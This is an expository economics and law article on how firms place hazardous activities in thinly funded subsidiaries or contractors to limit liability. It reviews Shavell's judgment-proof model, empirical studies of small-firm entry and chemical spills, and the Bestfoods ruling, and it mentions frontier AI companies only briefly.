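# Moving hazardous work into thinly funded companies to limit liability, and what it means for frontier AI

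## How a separate company limits what victims can collect

A court may order a company that injures people or damages their property to pay damages, a sum meant to compensate for the harm. The company pays from what it owns and any insurance it has bought. If these don't cover the award, the victims bear the rest of the loss. Economists and lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Some writers use the term only for defendants who own nothing, but the wider sense is more useful because most companies own something.

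A small firm in a dangerous trade may be judgment-proof because it is small. A large firm can deliberately put itself in the same position by placing its most hazardous work in a separate company with few assets and holding the rest of its wealth elsewhere. Since the 1980s, economists have examined why a firm might do this and whether firms in chemicals, oil and nuclear power have done it. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, can also form subsidiaries and hire contractors, so they might be able to move the training or deployment of a model in the same way.

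### Limited liability and asset partitioning

A separate company limits what victims can collect because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they put into it but do not owe its debts. A person who buys $1,000 of shares in a company that later owes billions loses only the $1,000. The rule also protects a parent company, i.e., a company that owns another. A business can therefore divide itself among several legal companies so that the creditors of one cannot reach the assets of another, which legal scholars call asset partitioning. A bank can read a borrower's accounts before it lends and charge more if they look weak. An accident victim with a court award is also a creditor, but someone like a pedestrian hit by a company's vehicle had no chance to take these precautions.

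People can usually form a company with very little money in it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that American state statutes typically set no minimum capital for a new corporation, and that Kentucky had dropped its old requirement of $1,000. Such a company is thinly funded if its assets and insurance are small compared with the harm it could cause.

The most familiar way to partition is to put the hazardous work in a subsidiary. The parent owns the shares and collects the profits as dividends, while a victim of the subsidiary's accident can ordinarily claim only against the subsidiary. In a spin-off, the parent separates the hazardous business, gives or sells it to shareholders as an independent company, and gives up control of it. A firm can also stop doing the work and buy the hazardous input or service from an outside contractor, who then bears the liability with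 whatever assets it has.

Some companies keep the hazardous activity and move only the property to another owner. A parent or an investor holds the land and machines and leases them to the operating company, which then owns little that a victim could seize. Secured debt has a similar effect in bankruptcy. A secured lender has a claim on particular property, such as a building or a ship, and collects from that property before accident victims do.

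New York's taxi trade combined several of these methods. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) draws on press reports about the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41%. Most of the city's 12,000 cabs carried minimal insurance. The valuable asset was the medallion, the city's licence to operate a cab, worth about $275,000. Owners often borrowed so much against it that little value was left for a victim who tried to seize it. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies holding two or three medallions each. An earlier draft of the paper (Che and Spier, 2005) describes a man left permanently disabled by a 1992 accident. A jury awarded him $3.2 million, but he settled with the taxi company for $132,000. Courts can make owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability, which is called veil piercing, but in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 taxi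 case, the court held that thin funding alone was not enough to justify it.

### Why limited assets weaken care

Thin funding can leave victims uncompensated, and it also affects how an injurer behaves before an accident. Shavell's article is the starting point for nearly all later work on this second effect. He observed that an injurer with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a liability of $100,000 the same as one that brings a liability of $30,000, since either takes all he has, so the remaining $70,000 has no influence on what he does.

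A little notation makes the consequence precise. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, D the harm an accident does, and A the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society as a whole is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × D,

the cost of care plus the average harm. The injurer, however, minimises

x + p(x) × min(D, A),

where min(D, A) is the smaller of harm and assets. (Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, restate Shavell's model in this form.) If A is at least as large as D, the two expressions agree and the injurer takes the right amount of care. If A is smaller, each reduction in the probability of an accident saves him only A where it saves society D. He stops spending too early, and the poorer he is the earlier he stops.

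Shavell identified two further effects. First, an injurer may take up an activity that he should leave alone. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most the utility can lose is $100 million. Second, an injurer who can't pay for the accidents he might cause has little reason to buy insurance that would. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for liability that he would never have borne.

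### A worked example

In this example, a group of companies has assets of $5 billion, and one of its activities could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm. The probability of an accident is 2%, or 1% if the group spends $5 million on care. The group can run the activity itself or place it in a separate company with assets of $50 million. The figures below are the owners' expected costs, which are the cost of care plus the probability of an accident multiplied by what the owners would lose in one.

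| Who runs the activity | Without the extra care | With $5 million of care |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group, $5 billion in assets | $20 million | $15 million |
| A separate company, $50 million in assets | $1 million | $5.5 million |

If the group stays whole, it takes care, because its expected cost is $15 million with care and $20 million without. The separate company doesn't take care, because an accident can cost it at most $50 million, and halving the probability would save it only $500,000 on average, a tenth of the $5 million that care costs. Separation therefore lowers the owners' expected cost from $15 million to $1 million.

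Most of that saving comes at the victims' expense. When the whole group is liable, expected harm is $10 million and the group pays all of it. With a separate company, expected harm doubles to $20 million and victims can expect to collect $1 million. If the accident occurs, they collect five cents for each dollar of harm. In expectation, the victims are $19 million worse off and the owners are $14 million better off. The $5 million difference is a net loss to society, which saves $5 million on care but suffers $10 million more in expected harm.

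Enough funding to make the separate company take adequate care may still be far too little to compensate victims. The extra care lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point, so it pays for itself only once the company has $500 million at stake. A company with, say, $600 million would take the care but still leave victims $400 million short after an accident.

The example also illustrates Shavell's point about taking up activities that are not worth their risks. Suppose the activity earns $10 million before any accident costs. The whole group would abandon it, because its expected cost of $15 million exceeds the earnings. The separate company would go ahead and expect a profit of $9 million, although the expected harm is $20 million.

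These results assume that the owners are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average outcomes and would not pay extra to avoid a large loss. They also assume that the owners buy no insurance. The model predicts this for such owners because full cover at a fair price, together with the care, would cost the separate company $15 million, against $1 million if it goes without. A law that required insurance or a minimum level of assets would change the figures, as would a statutory cap on damages. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses the first two requirements. Finally, the results assume that victims cannot collect from the parent by any route and that separation is free. In practice, separation always costs something, since a group that runs an activity in a separate company may pay more tax, borrow on worse terms, and spend money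 on lawyers and coordination. If this cost exceeds $14 million, the group is better off not separating.

The example also assumes strict liability, under which the injurer pays for the harm however careful he was. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires the $5 million of care. The whole group then spends the $5 million and owes nothing after an accident, so its cost falls from $15 million to $5 million. The separate company still prefers to skip the care and risk its $50 million, at an expected cost of $1 million. Separation therefore saves the owners $4 million, less than a third of what it saved before. The company would also find care worthwhile with only $250 million, half as much as before. Shavell concluded more generally that the problem is less pronounced under negligence because careful injurers escape liability.

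### When a judgment-proof company takes too much care

The example assumes that the $5 million for care came from outside the $50 million that victims could reach, and dropping this assumption can reverse the result. Shavell assumed something similar when he treated care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. But firms mostly take care by spending money, and Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that an injurer who does so may take too little care or too much.

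If an accident would bankrupt a company, each extra dollar it spends on safety is a dollar that victims can no longer collect. The owners would lose that dollar anyway in an accident, so, as Miceli and Segerson explain, spending it on safety effectively costs them only one dollar times the probability that no accident happens. This discount, which victims finance, encourages the company to spend more on safety. But the company also has an incentive to spend too little, because it has less to lose than the harm it could do. For a poor company, the discount is too small to offset that incentive. As the company's assets approach the size of the harm, the incentive to spend too little weakens while the discount remains, and the company can spend more on safety than is best for society.

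Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, narrowed the conditions further. Overspending can arise only for measures that make an accident less likely, not for those that only limit the damage. They also found a second cause, which operates even where care does not reduce the assets available to victims. A company may drop one kind of care and partly make up for it with another. In an example from Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, a ship can carry navigation devices, which prevent wrecks, and lifeboats, which save people after a wreck. Suppose lifeboats would reduce the harm from a wreck from $200 million to $40 million, and the shipowner has $50 million. The lifeboats would prevent $160 million of harm in a wreck but save the owner only $10 million, so he may well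 leave them ashore. Each wreck then costs him $50 million instead of $40 million, so he buys more navigation equipment than he would have with the lifeboats on board, but the ship is no safer overall.

Beard's effect is small in the worked example. The probability of an accident is 1% or 2%, so the discount on care is a cent or two per dollar. A separate company with only $50 million would still refuse the extra care. A company with assets of exactly $1 billion, where the incentive to overspend is about as strong as it gets, would pay at most $10.1 million for a measure worth $10 million to society. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) similarly concludes that the effect requires quite specific assumptions and is likely to be small even when they hold. For rare and very large accidents, too little care is a far more serious worry than too much.

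### The assets at risk are a choice

*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) raises a deeper objection to Beard's result. It argues that if the owners act in their own interest, a company that cannot cover the harm it might do will pay out its profits as dividends as soon as it earns them, because every dollar it keeps is one more dollar to lose, with no offsetting benefit. (In the worked example, $10 million of retained profit would add $200,000 to the owners' expected loss.) Once the company has paid out its spare cash, each dollar spent on care is a dollar less for the shareholders, so the discount on care disappears and the company takes too little care, as Shavell had said. The argument covers companies that raise all their money from shareholders. A company that buys its safety equipment on credit, on terms that ignore how careful it is, could still overspend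 on care.

The paper's more important contribution, reflected in its title, is to treat a firm's wealth as something its owners decide. Van 't Veld and colleagues show owners doing this through dividends, subsidiaries, spin-offs and purchases from outside suppliers. Earlier models took the firm's wealth as given and asked how the firm would behave. In the worked example, the group chose the $50 million figure, and would have chosen less if the activity could run on less.

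Owners can also limit what victims collect by borrowing from a lender who is repaid first. In an example from Che and Spier, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, which keeps its value and will bring in a further $200 in cash. There is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the lender collects before the victims, he is certain to be repaid and charges no interest. After an accident, he takes the medallion and the victims get the $200. If the victims collected first, they would get the whole $500, and the lender would demand about $333 when there is no accident to make up for getting nothing when there is one. Putting the lender first therefore makes the entrepreneur $30 better off on average and the victims $30 worse off.

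Secured debt can also make the borrower more careful. Suppose that taking care costs him $18 worth of effort and reduces the probability of an accident from 20% to 10%. With the cheap secured loan he has $200 to lose, so care is worth $20 to him and he takes it. With the more expensive unsecured loan he has only $167 to lose, so care is worth $16.70 and he doesn't take it. Secured debt would therefore improve safety if the amount of borrowing were fixed.

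The entrepreneur can also borrow against the $200 and spend or hide the money at once, which leaves nothing for victims and gives him no reason to take care. In the 2005 draft's formal model, a company whose owners can take out borrowed cash without much loss will borrow up to its full value and take no care at all. This can happen even when the company could have paid for the harm in full. The same model covers a subsidiary that rents its assets from its parent, with the parent in the lender's place. Che and Spier propose letting lenders collect ahead of victims only up to a set limit, which would preserve the cheap loan and remove the reason to borrow more.

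Che and Spier acknowledge that a loan or sale only exchanges one asset for another, and that victims can claim any cash left in the company. To keep it from victims, the owners have to take it out, for example as dividends, share buybacks or higher salaries, but creditors can reverse some of these payments under fraudulent transfer law.

These models describe what behaviour would be profitable, and van 't Veld and colleagues support theirs with mostly anecdotal evidence. It comes from the months around the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in American waters. According to *Wall Street Journal* reports they cite, refiners began to avoid legal ownership of oil until it reached their plants, and one Texas trader offered to own it in transit, and bear the liability risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel. They also cite a count of ocean-going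 tankers in the American trade, which found that the share owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period was before the Act, so the figures alone cannot show that the Act caused the rise.

Competition complicates the search for such evidence, because small firms could multiply in a hazardous industry after liability rises even if no large firm had moved any work out. In the worked example, a firm that can pay for its accidents must earn at least $15 million to cover them and the cost of care, while a thinly funded rival needs $1 million and can charge less. *Procurement and Accidents*, an analysis of auctions for projects that may harm outsiders, finds that limited liability leads less solvent firms to bid more aggressively, so the auction tends to select contractors with little capital. Van 't Veld and colleagues reach an extreme version of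 this result. If large firms have no cost advantage in production or in preventing accidents, only the smallest firms, which are least able to pay, survive once the law imposes liability.

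## Ringleb and Wiggins on small firms in hazardous industries, 1967 to 1980

In the much-cited *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied whether firms move hazardous work out of liability's reach, focusing on diseases that workers develop years after exposure to dangerous substances. They examined the entry of small firms across the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when American law exposed companies to much larger claims for such diseases. They found more small-firm entry in the more hazardous industries and suggested that larger firms had been handing over their most dangerous tasks. However, they inferred this from the pattern of entry without observing it directly, and later researchers have found other explanations for the same pattern.

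### Why slow-acting hazards favour separation

Ringleb and Wiggins start their argument with latent harm, injury that appears years after the exposure that caused it, such as cancer from asbestos or vinyl chloride. The damages can be very large, which gives a company a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the delay gives it many ways to do so.

After a sudden accident, such as an explosion, victims can collect from whatever the company owns that day. Suppose instead that a company's workers handle a carcinogen. The company owns $2 million of equipment and makes a profit of $1 million a year, and after 20 years the workers' illnesses lead to claims of $50 million. If the company has kept its profits, the workers can collect $22 million. If the owners have taken the profits as dividends each year, then sold the equipment, kept the proceeds and closed the company shortly before the claims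 arrive, the workers collect nothing. Fraudulent transfer law lets creditors reverse some such payments, but claims that arise two decades later will probably come too late to reverse most of them.

A large firm with many lines of business can't shut down as easily, because it would have to close its safe and profitable lines along with the hazardous one. Putting the hazardous task in a separate company removes that obstacle. The method suits work that needs little equipment, or equipment that is easy to resell, because closing the company then costs the owners little.

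Ringleb and Wiggins focused on vertical divestiture, in which a firm hands one stage of its production to an outside supplier. The exposed workers are then the supplier's employees, and their claims are initially against the supplier. In a book chapter reissuing the article, Ringleb and Wiggins (2002) called the attractiveness of liability as a remedy for such hazards "somewhat superficial", because the liability system acts only after an injury.

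Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, describe how in 1973 Allied Chemical contracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. The company bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the Kepone back to it. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and the plant's emissions sometimes halted traffic nearby. In 1975 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called for the plant to be dismantled and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 and never paid. Alberini and Austin present this as an example of firms delegating risky work to avoid liability, but they cite no evidence about Allied's reasons. Despite the contract, Allied was also polluting directly, by illegally discharging Kepone into the James River.

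### What Ringleb and Wiggins measured

The law changed in the early 1970s. Alberini and Austin describe the change as the imposition of strict liability for harm to workers from carcinogens. Ringleb and Wiggins's study period starts a few years before the change and ends several years after it.

According to van 't Veld and colleagues, Ringleb and Wiggins measured an industry's hazard by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. This suits latent harm better than a count of workplace injuries would, because most recorded injuries, such as falls and burns, show up at once. However, it measures exposure rather than the damages that firms expected to pay, so an industry with many lightly exposed workers could rank above one in which fewer workers were in serious danger.

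Ringleb and Wiggins then ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with others, to relate small-firm entry to hazard. They found a strong association between the two, with small firms entering an industry faster after liability rose when its workers were exposed to carcinogens more often.

If small businesses had become more common throughout the American economy in the 1970s, they would have multiplied in safe industries too. Comparing industries addresses this alternative explanation and indicates that something drew small businesses to hazardous industries in particular.

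Regulation, as well as liability, may explain the growth in small firms in hazardous industries. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety, also dates from the early 1970s. Alberini and Austin mention that it requires larger companies handling dangerous chemicals to prepare formal emergency plans but exempts smaller ones. Lighter rules for small firms would encourage them in these industries even if no one had considered damages.

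Even if liability was the cause, it doesn't follow that large firms divested anything. A new small corporation may be a large firm's subsidiary, supplier or competitor, or have no connection to it. It may even be an old business whose owner has just incorporated it to protect his house and savings, which limits his liability but moves no work out of a large firm. Ringleb and Wiggins did not trace parents, subsidiaries or the capital of the new firms, so they could not tell these cases apart. A small firm is also not judgment-proof if it carries enough insurance. In the 2002 chapter they claimed only that the link between liability rules and entry "suggests that divestiture may be a significant problem".

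### Small firms can enter without any divestiture

Van 't Veld and colleagues suggested that the undercutting in their model, where thinly funded firms drive out rivals that expect to pay for accidents, could also explain Ringleb and Wiggins's result. But in the same model, liability favours large firms if they are so much better at preventing accidents that a firm twice the size has no more accidents in total for the same safety spending per unit of capital. This is because a firm's competitiveness depends on its liability per unit of output, and a large firm can spread the cost of an accident over more units. If liability did cause the entry that Ringleb and Wiggins found, the hazardous industries of the 1970s can't have had economies of scale that strong in accident prevention.

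The divestiture and undercutting explanations both rely on small firms being unable to pay. Hamilton (1998) showed in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* that entry can occur even when every firm can pay in full. In his model, identical firms take the market price as given and choose how much to produce and how safe to be. Firms enter or leave the industry until none makes more than a normal profit. Greater liability always makes each firm safer, but its effect on the number of firms depends on how the liability grows with a firm's output.

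To put numbers on Hamilton's example, suppose that after an accident a firm owes $100 plus $1 times the square of its output. Its production cost per unit is $0.20 divided by the probability of an accident, so safer production costs more. Buyers take 2,000 units minus 100 for every dollar of the price. The first row of the table shows the outcome, and the other rows show how it changes after three different increases in liability.

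| What a firm owes after an accident | Output per firm | Chance of an accident per firm | Price | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 + $1 × output² | 10 | 10% | $4.00 | 160 |
| $100 + $4 × output² | 5 | 7% | $5.66 | 287 |
| $400 + $1 × output² | 20 | 7% | $5.66 | 72 |
| $200 + $2 × output² | 10 | 7% | $5.66 | 143 |

In the second row, the part of the liability that grows with output has quadrupled. A firm that kept making 10 units would owe $500 after an accident, so it cuts its output to 5 units and would owe $200, as before. The higher price reduces total sales from 1,600 units to about 1,434, but because each firm now makes half as much, the market supports 127 more firms. Someone counting firms would see many small ones enter after liability rose, even though each could pay its victims and no firm had divested anything.

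The other two rows show that the effect depends on the kind of increase. If the fixed part quadruples, firms grow larger to spread it over more output, and the number of firms falls by more than half. If both parts double, as happens when courts double every award, each firm produces as much as before and the number of firms falls along with sales.

Hamilton's general condition makes the same point. Let ε be the increase in liability for one more unit of output, divided by the increase in average liability per unit. Let η be the percentage fall in price needed to sell 1% more, and let ξ be the percentage by which the harm from one more unit rises when output grows by 1%. The number of firms rises if, and only if,

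(ε − 1) × η / ξ > expected harm / revenue,

where the right-hand side refers to a single firm. In the second row ε is 2 and the condition holds easily. When every award doubles, ε is 1, the left-hand side is zero, and firms leave. The condition is easier to meet when expected harm is small relative to revenue, and Hamilton points out that these are the industries in which insolvency is least likely to matter.

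Hamilton concluded that entry is "not sufficient evidence" for divestiture, and logically he is right. It is much less clear that his mechanism explains what happened between 1967 and 1980. It requires liability to have risen disproportionately for firms with more output, and he gives no evidence that the law on occupational disease changed in that way. His model also assumes identical firms, which all shrink together, whereas in Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation, small specialists appear alongside larger firms that continue the rest of their business.

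In Hamilton's model, the new firms pay for all the harm they do and take the right amount of care, whereas thinly funded firms take too little care and leave victims uncompensated for much of the harm. The count of new firms could be the same in both cases.

### Whether large firms gave up hazardous tasks

If large firms had been divesting hazardous tasks, hazardous industries should have become less vertically integrated, with firms performing fewer stages of production themselves. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb (1992), in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, studied this in industries where employees worked with hazardous materials. They found that firms facing legal exposure were more likely to adopt production that was not vertically integrated, and that small firms' production in the industry increased. They thought both changes reduced large firms' liability.

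This is closer to Ringleb and Wiggins's claim than the entry of new firms is, because it concerns how the larger firms organised their work. Hamilton's model has only one stage of production and does not explain why firms would buy more from outside suppliers. Being undercut by thinly funded rivals would not necessarily lead them to do so either. Van 't Veld and colleagues therefore saw their explanation as a complement to Ringleb and Wiggins's.

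However, as van 't Veld and colleagues note, Barney and colleagues used the same data as Ringleb and Wiggins with somewhat different statistical models, and Ringleb was an author of both studies. The Barney study is therefore not independent confirmation, because any peculiarity of the data or the period would affect both results.

Vertical integration can also fall for reasons other than avoiding damages. A specialist with trained staff and the right equipment may handle a dangerous material more cheaply and safely than a manufacturer for whom it is a sideline. When liability rises, manufacturers have more reason to hire such specialists. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know whether the suppliers could pay for the harm they might cause. A measure of vertical integration may also miss subsidiaries, because a group that moves a task into a subsidiary still owns both stages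 of production.

### Toxic spills under state liability laws

Alberini and Austin looked for similar behaviour using other data and a different kind of liability. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters strictly liable for the cost of cleaning up the worst contaminated sites. Many states passed their own versions for sites that the federal programme does not cover. Some imposed strict liability, while others made polluters pay only if they had been negligent. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and forty had it by 1995, so Alberini and Austin could compare states with each other and over time.

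Alberini and Austin's first study, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), used reports to the EPA to count spills of acids, ammonia, chlorine and certain solvents at industrial sites between 1987 and 1995. They had no data on firms' assets, so they used plant size instead, treating plants with fewer than 20 employees as small. These plants made up about two-thirds of all manufacturing establishments but only about 2% of the value of shipments.

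States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than states with negligence rules, even after Alberini and Austin accounted for the number of plants of each size. A 1% increase in the number of small plants was associated with about 0.6% more acid spills and 1.6% more chlorine spills, but having more large plants was not associated with more spills of either kind. For ammonia and a group of four common solvents, there was no statistically reliable difference between small and large plants.

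Alberini and Austin considered several explanations for the higher number of spills. Strict liability might have made firms less careful, or it might have led large firms to spin off risky work into small companies. States with strict liability might have differed in some way that the study did not measure, or might have reported more of their spills.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* moves from counting spills to counting the people injured in them. The average state had 13 injuries a year, with a standard deviation of 54, so a few large accidents could strongly affect any estimate. In a first regression, strict-liability states had more than twice as many injuries as comparable negligence states. After accounting for permanent differences between states, the gap shrank to about 40%.

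The remaining gap might exist because states adopted strict liability in response to serious spills. Alberini and Austin therefore estimated the probability that a state would have strict liability, given its past spills and injuries, its industry, its voters' politics and education, and its budget. Past spills and injuries both strongly predicted adoption. When they replaced the law itself with this estimated probability in the injury regression, the result reversed, and strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries, by their estimate. Using past injuries this way is questionable, because a state with many injuries last year may well have many this year under any law. But that problem would probably make strict liability look worse than it is, and they still found fewer injuries under it.

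Their evidence on plant size comes from another regression that estimated separate effects for the two kinds of state. The table gives the percentage change in injuries associated with a 1% increase in the number of manufacturing plants of each size. The figures in brackets are t-statistics. Estimates with t-statistics larger than about 2, ignoring the sign, usually count as statistically significant.

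| Manufacturing plants | Strict-liability states | Negligence states |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 employees | 1.24 (3.39) | −1.10 (−1.32) |
| 20 or more employees | 0.04 (0.40) | 1.73 (2.42) |

Injuries rose with the number of larger plants in negligence states, but with the number of small plants in strict-liability states. A state with the average 4,763 small plants and 13 injuries a year could expect between one and two more injuries if it had strict liability and 476 more small plants.

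Alberini and Austin thought the pattern supported the idea that strict liability led larger firms to spin off or delegate risky production, a tendency they called "fairly widespread". They also argued that safety rules exempting small plants could not explain the pattern, because such rules would also apply in negligence states, where injuries were associated with larger plants.

The ordinary judgment-proof problem can explain part of the pattern without any movement of work. If larger firms, which had more to lose, responded to strict liability by preventing spills, the number of larger plants would stop predicting injuries. But greater care by large firms wouldn't explain why the small-plant estimate is higher in strict-liability states. A shift of risky processes to small plants would account for that. Small firms might also have taken less care under strict liability, although it is harder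 to see why.

These estimates may also be imprecise. The EPA reports usually did not identify the firm responsible for a spill, so Alberini and Austin knew how many small plants a state had but not whether those plants caused the injuries. States with a lot of industry tend to have many plants of both sizes, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimate for larger manufacturing plants moved from −0.70 in the first regression to −7.10 in one that allowed for permanent differences between states, and then to 0.72 when they modelled the adoption of the law. They also had to leave out some control variables to obtain the separate estimates, and they could not fully correct the t-statistics for the uncertainty in the estimated probability of adoption. A plant with 15 employees may also belong to a very large company.

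The abstract of another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes more narrowly that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but that their number has not necessarily grown in response to the state laws. Ringleb and Wiggins, by contrast, used growth in the number of small firms as their evidence.

The two results can both be right. Large firms may have passed risky work to existing small firms, which would change what those firms did but not how many there were. The federal Superfund law had also imposed strict liability since 1980, so firms that wanted to divest because of cleanup costs may have done so before the spill data begin in 1987. Finally, Alberini and Austin counted only injuries that appeared at the time of a spill. Owners don't have 20 years to empty a company before those claims arrive, so the spill data do not test Ringleb and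 Wiggins's argument about latent harm.

None of these later researchers disputes that small firms entered the more hazardous industries faster between 1967 and 1980. Barney and colleagues' finding makes it more likely that some hazardous work left larger firms, and the spill data are consistent with a similar shift in another setting. The motive and the new firms' inability to pay are still inferences, and industry and state totals are unlikely to settle either point. Alberini and Austin hoped to use data on individual firms next, and researchers have since used records that link particular chemical plants to their parent companies.

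## Chemical plants after a Supreme Court ruling protected parent companies

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when a parent company has to pay to clean up a site that its subsidiary polluted. The ruling gave parents much more protection in some parts of the country and changed little in the rest. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the two areas after the ruling to test whether protecting parent companies affects how their plants operate.

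### The split among the appeals courts

Superfund liability falls on a site's owners and operators. A subsidiary usually owns its plant, so the government's best chance of holding the parent liable was to argue that the parent had operated the plant. Congress had not said when a parent counts as an operator. A lot of money could depend on the answer, since the average cleanup on the EPA's priority list costs $43 million and some cost far more. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, for example, but recovered only a fraction after Lyondell filed for bankruptcy.

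Federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states called a circuit, had settled on three different tests.

| Test before 1998 | When a parent had to pay as an operator | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | It had the power to control the polluter's activities | Fourth, Eighth, Ninth |
| Actual control | The subsidiary did not act independently, for example because the parent took part in its daily operations | First, Second, Third, Eleventh |
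| Veil piercing only | State law allowed a court to disregard the subsidiary's separate existence | Fifth, Sixth, Seventh, Tenth |

The Supreme Court case concerned a chemical plant in Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, formed a wholly owned subsidiary in 1965 to buy the plant. Story Chemical bought it in 1972 and went bankrupt in 1977. A subsidiary of Aerojet-General then bought it from the bankruptcy trustee. State inspectors had found thousands of leaking drums of waste there, and in 1981 the EPA drew up a cleanup plan that would cost tens of millions of dollars.

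The government sued both parents in 1989, and the district court held them liable as operators. In CPC's case, the court pointed to the officers and directors CPC shared with its subsidiary and to a CPC employee who had shaped the plant's environmental policy. The Sixth Circuit reversed. It held that a parent could be liable only if a court pierced the corporate veil, and it found no fraud or injustice to justify doing so.

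### Two routes to a parent company

Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected the two broader tests but did not go quite as far as the Sixth Circuit. Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*, describe the two remaining routes to parent liability as derivative and direct. A parent is derivatively liable for what its subsidiary did only if a court pierces the corporate veil, and directly liable if it ran the plant itself. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) told clients that direct liability depends on the parent's relationship with the facility, not its general relationship with the subsidiary.

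A parent can therefore appoint the subsidiary's directors, monitor its performance, approve its budgets and set its general policies without becoming an operator. Akey and Appel list four situations in which it might become one:

- The parent leases the site from the subsidiary and runs its own operations there.
- The parent and the subsidiary run the plant as a joint venture.
- Someone who holds office in both companies makes decisions about waste that benefit the parent at the subsidiary's expense.
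- A parent employee with no position at the subsidiary controls how the plant handles hazardous substances.

The Court thought CPC might fit the last description, because one of its agents had taken an active part in the plant's environmental affairs. It sent the case back to the district court.

A parent company can be directly liable without proof of fraud, and dividing the group into more companies doesn't remove that liability if the parent's own people still run the plant. However, the parent can usually avoid direct liability by leaving the hazardous work to the subsidiary's staff. The government then has to try to pierce the corporate veil.

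The test for veil piercing varies by state, but courts usually ask whether the company is merely an "alter ego" of its owner and whether the owner has used it to commit fraud or injustice. *Sweeping it under the rug* (Lee and Bansal, 2024) gives two grounds on which American courts hold parents liable. Either the subsidiary served a fraudulent purpose, or the parent was so involved in running it that the subsidiary failed to maintain its corporate formalities, such as keeping its own records and holding its own board meetings. Plaintiffs also often argue that the parent gave the subsidiary too little money, but Akey and Appel cite a study by the legal scholars Macey and Mitts, who found that this rarely, if ever, suffices by itself. It did not suffice in the New York taxi case of 1966.

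Courts rarely pierce the corporate veil, but their willingness to do so varies by country. According to research that Lee and Bansal cite, courts are least willing in Great Britain and most willing in Germany. It's hard to infer from court decisions how well the veil protects parents, because victims with hopeless claims rarely sue and parents with weak defences tend to settle. The cases that judges decide are therefore unrepresentative, and a parent could be very safe even if plaintiffs won a fair share of them. How companies behave when the rule changes is better evidence of how much they value the protection.

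### Why the ruling works as a natural experiment

The government usually brings Superfund claims where the plant is, so the plant's location, not the parent's headquarters, determined which test applied. About half of the plants in Akey and Appel's sample were in circuits that had used one of the broader tests, so their parents gained protection in 1998. The other half were in circuits that already required veil piercing and served as the comparison group.

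Akey and Appel used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much each group changed after the ruling and subtracted one change from the other. Total emissions were falling in the 1990s, so comparing the years before and after 1998 would have mixed the effect of the ruling with this trend. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally.

The law also changed slightly for the comparison group. Courts that required veil piercing had not recognised direct liability for operators, which the Supreme Court now allowed. Some parents in those circuits may therefore have become slightly more exposed to liability. If they responded by polluting less, the estimates would overstate how much pollution rose where parents gained protection.

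The data come from the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory for 1994 to 2003. Plants in certain industries must report to it if they have at least ten full-time employees and use enough of a listed chemical. They report how many pounds of each chemical they release into the ground, air and water. The sample has 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each and 3.9 chemicals per plant. Chemical manufacturers make up about a quarter of the sample, and many of the other plants make metals, metal products or vehicles. Akey and Appel focused on releases into the ground, such as waste sent to landfills or injected into wells, because Superfund cleanups mostly deal with soil and groundwater.

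The main statistical model gives each plant its own baseline. It also compares plants with the same parent in the same year, so a parent's general financial troubles or a change in its management can't explain the result. The estimates therefore depend mainly on parents that owned plants in both kinds of circuit.

### More pollution without more production

In the five years after the ruling, ground emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the comparison plants. The table gives the main results as percentages of the sample average.

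| Outcome | Change relative to comparison plants |
|---|---|
| Ground emissions, all plants with parents | 5% to 9% higher |
| Ground emissions, plants with publicly traded parents | About 17% higher |
| Changes to the production process that reduce pollution | 15% to 17% fewer |
| Changes to operating practices that reduce pollution | No detectable change |
| Production and employment | No detectable change |

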